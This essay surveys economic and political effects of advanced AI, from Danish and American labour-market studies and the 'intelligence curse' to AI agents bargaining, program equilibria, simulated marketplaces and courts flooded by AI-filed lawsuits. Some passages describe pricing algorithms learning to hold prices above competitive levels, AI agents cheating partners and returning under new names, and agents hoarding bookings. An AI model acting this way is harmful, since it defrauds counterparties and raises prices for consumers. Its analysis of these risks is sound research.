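The fiscal part of the intelligence curse depends on AI replacing workers on a large scale. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard looked for early signs of this in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots might affect, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no significant effect on either and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

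Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a larger change among young workers in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), which used records from the largest American payroll company. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed jobs, and the three have since raised that estimate. Employment of older workers in the same jobs had not fallen. The decline among young workers was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and did not appear where they mostly use it to help them do it themselves.

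These findings would be compatible even if they came from the same country. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8 percent of an occupation, a 13 percent fall in their employment reduces its total employment by only about 1 percent, which a study of workers of all ages could easily miss. Interest rates and earlier over-hiring may also explain part of the American decline, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for changes that affected a whole company.

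Neither result implies a loss of tax revenue close to what the intelligence curse requires. But the Danish study mostly concerns chatbots that helped people with parts of their jobs, so it doesn't show what would happen if AI could do nearly all of most jobs at lower cost. The American result may be an early sign of that, or it may reflect a change in how companies recruit beginners.

### Whether people can act while they still have leverage

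Voters in a democracy can act before they lose their jobs. In the election example, a refusal to work has to reduce output by a third to protect the vote. If a refusal would cut output by 60 percent today and automation lowers that figure by 3 percentage points a year, people have about nine years before the threat becomes too weak. If the figure falls by 10 points a year, they have less than three. A reform that takes five years to pass would be in time only in the slower case.

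Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would keep people out of poverty, but it wouldn't replace the leverage they had as workers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could shift the problem from the economy to the state. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens depends on their work and cooperation. If citizens lived on payments from the government instead, they would depend on it, and it could threaten to stop the payments.

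Giving people shares in AI companies instead of payments might help, because a government usually finds it harder to seize property than to cut a benefit. In *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, the economist Branko Milanovic thinks that income from capital could spread to people in the middle of the wealth distribution, although he expects inequality to rise. Only about 3 percent of Americans are now in the top tenth of both earners and capital owners.

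Shared ownership is still vulnerable if the owners have no say in how much they receive. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a public fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision the next year. Voters then elected a governor who had promised larger dividends. Residents had some influence over the payment through their votes, but their supposed stake in the fund gave them no legal right to a fixed share. A government that could cancel elections could probably also confiscate shares.

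Another response is to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson call this "machine usefulness". According to Carvalho, their history of technology, *Power and Progress* (2023), concludes that new machines raise wages only if they complement workers or if workers have enough power to claim a share. In the education example, AI that raised the gain in output from 30 to 50 would raise the tax return from 12 to 20, giving the state more reason to invest in people. The Intelligence Curse also recommends technologies that keep people economically relevant.

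Companies won't necessarily choose such technologies, partly because taxes can favour replacement. Suppose a worker costs a company 100, of which 25 is tax, and an untaxed AI system does the same work for 80. The company will replace the worker, although without the tax he would cost only 75. Equal taxes on people and machines would save his job, but not if the system's price fell to 40. Acemoglu and Johnson expected AI to lower many people's wages without making most of them unemployable, so their proposal suits a world in which people can still do something valuable that machines can't.

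Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that gradual accounts of disempowerment treat people as onlookers and leave out how they interpret a technology, organise against it and fight over it. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Countries also have different institutions, so AI may spread quickly in one and meet strong labour protections in another. People might even force a halt before advanced AI exists, just because they expect it. Jedlička calls such a break in social behaviour a "social singularity".

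Jedlička's criticism is partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues mainly discuss pressures that reinforce one another. But they do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and opinion. Jedlička also doesn't specify when resistance would be strong enough to change the outcome. He accepts that disempowerment might continue for a long time before people rebelled, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order.

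Jedlička's historical cases suggest that resistance works better when the other side needs the people who resist. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. American screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023, after a strike of nearly five months, because studios couldn't make most of their programmes without them. He is probably right that many workers will organise, but they need to do so before AI can replace them.

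The powerful may also quarrel. Milanovic thinks that if 15 or 20 percent of the workforce became unemployable, giving them money would not end their discontent. He thinks some of the very rich might recruit them against other rich people, as happened in the late Roman republic. This would weaken the ruling group, which the election example treats as a single actor. It might also give people without jobs some influence again, though a struggle between oligarchs doesn't have to end in democracy.

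### Evidence that would decide between them

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. They think the curse is taking hold if ordinary countries' finances start to look more like those of resource-rich states. But Norway has stayed democratic, so what governments do with the money matters more than where it comes from.

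| Observation | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Democracies that come to rely on AI revenue cut schools and health care although most voters object | The intelligence curse |
| Those democracies keep or raise such spending for decades after most workers have become unnecessary | The reply that voters can stay in control |
| Officials keep their legal powers but almost never overrule an AI system, even when it is wrong | Gradual disempowerment |
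| One leader can change what the army's AI systems will obey, without anyone else's approval | The warning about coups |
| Strikes and protests win lasting limits on AI even in industries that could run without the strikers | Jedlička's critique |
| Wages or employment rise in the next few years | Neither side, since both allow for it |

A fair test would compare countries as their dependence on AI revenue grew at different speeds, much as Andersen and Ross did with oil. It would also have to separate new democracies from old ones like Norway. The test would be slow, and a country might lose its democracy before researchers had enough cases to compare.

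If a democracy carried on as before, it would be hard to tell whether its people still had enough leverage to defend it or whether the people who could end it had not yet tried. A government's response to a long strike would be better evidence than another ordinary election, because the strike would show how much the country still lost when people stopped work.

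## Advanced AI and the cost of making and enforcing agreements

Firms, courts and public agencies took their present form when agreements were expensive to make and enforce. A factory employs a mechanic to avoid haggling over every repair, and courts can keep up with their cases partly because suing costs too much for most people. AI agents are programs that can plan and carry out tasks for someone without supervision at each step. If they could search for partners, bargain, look for cheating and file lawsuits at almost no cost, some of these arrangements might stop working.

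### Which costs fall and which remain

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could cheaply do most of the work that makes markets expensive to use: learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking compliance. They expect agents to spread first in markets where people already hire help, such as house sales and recruitment. An agent also has less reason to hurry than a person. It could start bargaining over a summer 2027 holiday rental in January 2026 and negotiate with many owners at once.

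Cheaper bargaining doesn't guarantee a deal. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that people may be able to choose how stubborn their agents are. Suppose a buyer values a car at 10,000 and the seller values it at 6,000, so a sale creates a gain of 4,000. Two flexible agents split the gain equally. If only one agent insists on 3,000 of the gain, it gets that much and the other side gets 1,000. So a stubborn agent does better against a flexible one, but if both sides choose stubborn agents, there is no sale because their demands add up to more than 4,000.

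An agent must also know what its owner wants. This is fairly easy when the owner is selling a house and mostly cares about price and speed, but a buyer may care about dozens of things. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited pool of possible partners but represent their owners with slight errors. When enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves.

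Another problem is that an AI agent that has cheated can come back under a new name. A company has to register with a state before it can use that state's courts, but AI agents have no comparable system. In the raiding game, cheating a peaceful partner brings 8 instead of 6, so if a cheat can take a new name every season, each name has to cost at least 2 to remove his gain. Detecting cheats faster doesn't help if the names they abandon are worthless. The World Foundation scans people's irises to stop one person posing as many, but a verified person can still send out a dishonest agent.

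Someone also has to pay when an AI agent breaks an agreement. The law could make its owner responsible for everything it does, although courts seldom hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. It could instead let agents own assets and be sued in their own names, as companies are. But an agent that owns $1,000 can lose only $1,000, which won't deter it from a breach that brings in $5,000.

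### Why firms could grow or shrink

Hadfield and Koh argue that much of the limit on firm size comes from people, who share knowledge slowly and mostly would rather not work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, designers may be able to train them not to shirk, and a firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others. In a model that Koh developed with Jun Chen and Matthew Elliott, falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms operating in many industries.

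Shahidi and colleagues put more weight on the costs of using the market. If these fall, a firm can buy more of what it now does itself. In the earlier example of Coase's argument, a firm did 20 tasks itself, and equal percentage cuts in supervision and contracting costs left that number unchanged. If AI cut supervision costs by 99 percent and contracting costs by 90 percent, the firm would do 200 tasks itself. If it cut supervision costs by 90 percent and contracting costs by 99 percent, the firm would do only 2.

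Neither chapter measures which cost will fall further, but the problems of identity and liability suggest that firms might grow first. A firm knows which agents are its own and doesn't have to sue them, while two firms that deal through agents need to know whom each agent represents and who will pay if one breaks the deal. Better registration and liability rules would then favour smaller firms.

### Programs that read each other's code

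AI agents could also make a kind of agreement that people can't. In the raiding game, neighbours who met only once both raided and got 2 each, although peace would have given them 6 each. Suppose each neighbour sends a program to act for him, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. Both neighbours send a program that keeps the peace if the other program is identical to it and raids otherwise.

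The two programs match, so both neighbours get 6. A neighbour who sends any other program faces a raid and gets at most 2, so neither gains by changing his program. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), McAfee and Howard had found the same solution in the 1980s.

This peace doesn't depend on future meetings or on how much a raider could take. The fast boat raised the reward for raiding a peaceful neighbour from 8 to 11, but a neighbour who changes his program never meets a peaceful neighbour. Readable programs could therefore support an arrangement that the fast boat had ruled out. Mutual raiding is still an equilibrium too, because *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) allows programs that ignore their input. If both neighbours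 send a program that raids whatever it reads, neither gains by sending a different one.

With the simplest program, one extra space in either copy leads both to raid. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) instead uses programs that keep the peace if they find a mathematical proof that the other will, and raid if they don't. Each program's choice depends on the other's, so if there were a proof that both keep the peace, both would find it and do so. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a statement has a proof if one can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true". The programs therefore find a proof that both keep the peace, and they cooperate even if different people wrote them. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the approach to programs with limited computing power.

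A program could instead simulate the other and copy what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. One remedy is for each program to skip the simulation 5 percent of the time and keep the peace. The chain of simulations then ends after 20 steps on average, and both programs keep the peace. Someone who sent a program that always raids would get 8 in 5 percent of cases and 2 in the rest, or 2.3 on average, far below the 6 they would get by keeping the peace.

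Agreements that rely on showing code face several practical obstacles. A company has to prove that the code it shows is the code it runs. Today's AI agents also have hundreds of billions of numerical weights rather than a few readable rules, and even their developers can't reliably predict from the weights what an agent will do. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies a weaker requirement, in which players need only know how similar their programs are, but someone still has to measure the similarity honestly. Showing the code may also reveal the highest price a buyer would accept. Finally, even a program that is committed to ordering a delivery can't guarantee that the driver will arrive.

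Cooperation between programs can also harm everyone else. Two shops could use the same method to keep prices high, with each shop's program charging a high price only if the other's does too. Pricing algorithms may not need to read each other's code to do this. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory experiments in which independent algorithms learned to hold prices above the competitive level, and evidence of the same behaviour at German petrol stations.

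### Experiments with AI buyers and sellers

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers built a simulated market in which some AI agents bought for customers and others sold for businesses. Some experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The agents searched, asked questions, negotiated and paid. Because the researchers invented the customers and businesses, they could compare each purchase with the best one available.

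The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool worked perfectly, but they did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave fast replies an advantage of 10 to 30 times over better quality. If buyers behave like this, a business gains more by answering quickly than by improving what it sells. In Kerala, by contrast, phones helped because fishermen compared prices before choosing a market. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may compare offers better, but the experiment shows that a market can favor worse sellers even when searching takes very little time or money.

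Bargaining experiments give mixed results. Hadfield and Koh cite one from 2024 in which language models bargained broadly as economic theory predicts, and one from 2025 that found "large disparities" in the deals different agents got. If better agents cost more, people who can't afford them may also pay more for other things they buy.

In a 2025 field experiment that Shahidi and colleagues cite, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, and the people hired after them were more likely to still be in the job a month later. These results support the claim that AI can make screening cheaper without making it worse, but the applicants weren't using their own agents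 to flood the employer with applications.

When everyone uses an AI agent, the overall result can be bad even if each agent does its job well. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI systems that make extra restaurant bookings to make sure their users get a table. Suppose a district has 120 tables and 60 groups want to eat there. If every group's agent holds two bookings, every table is booked but half stay empty. No group gains by holding only one booking, because it would give up a free second choice. A charge for unused bookings would change that if it were higher than the value of the second choice.

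Shahidi and colleagues expect websites to introduce similar charges for posts, listings and other things that agents can produce in bulk. Cloudflare, a company that manages internet traffic, already lets websites charge AI agents for reading their pages. Such charges replace the effort that used to limit people's behaviour, though nobody had planned it as a limit. For example, the effort of writing a job application discouraged people who weren't really interested.

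### Courts that rely on suing being expensive

Sam Hammond's *AI and Leviathan*, written for the Foundation for American Innovation, applies Coase's reasoning to governments. People could in principle negotiate with every factory that pollutes their air, but it is easier for a government to tax the pollution. Governments must also be able to monitor their own staff. Hammond cites Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that the American federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 partly because railways and telegraphs let politicians monitor distant officials. He calls liberal democracy "the byproduct of a contingent technological equilibrium" and expects AI to change that equilibrium.

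This might happen in courts. Suppose 100,000 people each have a claim against a company, with the claims spread evenly between 100 and 700. If filing a claim costs 1,000, nobody files. If AI lawyers cut the cost to 20, everyone files. A court that can decide 10,000 cases a year then has a ten-year queue, and if another 100,000 claims arrive every year, the queue grows by nine years each year.

The delay won't discourage many people from suing. Someone who gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before values 100 in ten years' time at about 35, so even the smallest claim is worth the 20 it costs to file. A company that owes 400 has less reason to pay now, because paying in ten years costs it only about 139 in today's terms, unless the court adds interest. Cheaper lawsuits could therefore make the law less effective against the companies people are suing.

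But most disputes end in a settlement, and AI could make settling cheaper too. If agents on both sides predicted similar awards and settled nine claims in ten, the court would get 10,000 cases a year, as many as it can decide. Either outcome could sustain itself, because companies settle when a judge would soon make them pay, which keeps the queue short, and refuse to settle when the queue is long, which keeps it long.

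| Response | Claims decided in a year | Who does badly |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10,000 | People near the end of the queue |
| An extra filing fee of 620 | 10,000 | The 90,000 people with claims below 640 |
| An automated court | 100,000 | People whose kind of case it always gets wrong |
| Private arbitration | As many as someone will pay for | Whoever has no say in choosing the arbitrator |

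The higher fee removes the queue by making 90,000 people give up claims worth 33 million in total. A fee charged only to claimants who lose would deter weak claims more than small ones. If that fee were 100, a claimant with a 90 percent chance of winning would pay 10 on average, and one with a 10 percent chance would pay 90.

An automated court could decide all the claims, but people would probably want to appeal to a human judge. If they appealed one decision in ten, the appeals would take up all the human court's time. Copies of one system would also tend to repeat the same mistake in every similar case, whereas different human judges make different mistakes.

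Private arbitration has already had to handle large numbers of cheap claims. DoorDash, an American delivery company, required its couriers to take disputes to arbitration one by one, which usually discouraged them from filing. When more than 5,000 couriers filed claims through the same law firm, the company faced about $9.5 million in fees and resisted paying. In 2020 a federal judge ordered it to arbitrate. The arrangement had suited the company only while few couriers filed claims. Arbitration bodies have since written special rules and fees for mass claims.

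In a 2023 Foundation for American Innovation essay, Hammond describes a scenario in which AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm American courts in the early 2030s, and much civil and commercial law moves to private arbitration and AI judges. He presents this as informed speculation and gives no data on court filings. He expects regulators to face a similar overload, as AI accountants make tax returns more complicated and the tax office can audit fewer of them. On Forethought's podcast *ForeCast* (2026), he compared the problem to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a website so many requests that it can't answer the genuine ones. He suggested Estonia as a model because software can deal directly with its government's services.

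### Perfect enforcement of old laws

AI could also make it much cheaper for governments to enforce the law. Hammond argued in the same interview that perfect enforcement of existing laws would be "effectively totalitarian", because lawmakers wrote them expecting people to get away with most minor offences. Suppose the police catch speeding drivers on one trip in 200 and fine them $200 each time. Someone who speeds on 250 trips a year would then pay an average of $250 a year in fines. If cameras caught every offence, he would pay $50,000.

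If every speeding driver were caught, lawmakers could lower the fine without changing the average amount drivers pay for speeding. This might be fairer, since every speeding driver would pay a little instead of a few paying a lot. But lawmakers would also have to lower the penalties for thousands of other offences, and a government might prefer to keep the old ones. It could then detect everyone's offences and punish only its critics. This would give officials more power than punishing every offence would, because almost everyone breaks some minor rule and officials could choose whom to punish.

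Hammond thinks that constitutional rights will restrain governments more than private organisations. In his example, AI learns to detect lies from a recording of someone's face. A court couldn't force a defendant to take such a test, but an employer could secretly record a job applicant. A law against this would be hard to enforce, because the applicant would never know. He therefore expects liberal governments to grow weaker relative to the rest of society. That doesn't follow if governments can avoid some of the limits on their own surveillance by buying the information that companies collect.

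### AI as a way of summarising what people know

In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell gives a different account of what AI changes. He compares language models with markets, bureaucracies and elections, which all condense more knowledge than anyone could grasp into a simpler form that people can act on. A price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, an official category summarises people's circumstances, and a language model does something similar with a huge body of writing. Every summary leaves something out, so a new way of summarising changes what people know when they make decisions.

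Suppose a planning office receives 100,000 comments on a new road and asks a model for a one-page summary. The summary saves months of reading, which in Coase's terms is a reduction in transaction costs. But if 500 of the comments come from people who know that one stretch floods every winter, a summary of the main complaints may leave the flooding out, and the office then makes a different decision from the one it would have made after reading every comment.

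Farrell doesn't say which institutions would fail as a result, and he thinks the social sciences aren't ready to answer such questions. His account is therefore harder to test than Hammond's, but the two are compatible. Once many buyers or officials rely on a model's summaries, people gain by writing whatever the model will include in those summaries. Shahidi and colleagues note that businesses have already begun to write for AI models as well as for people.
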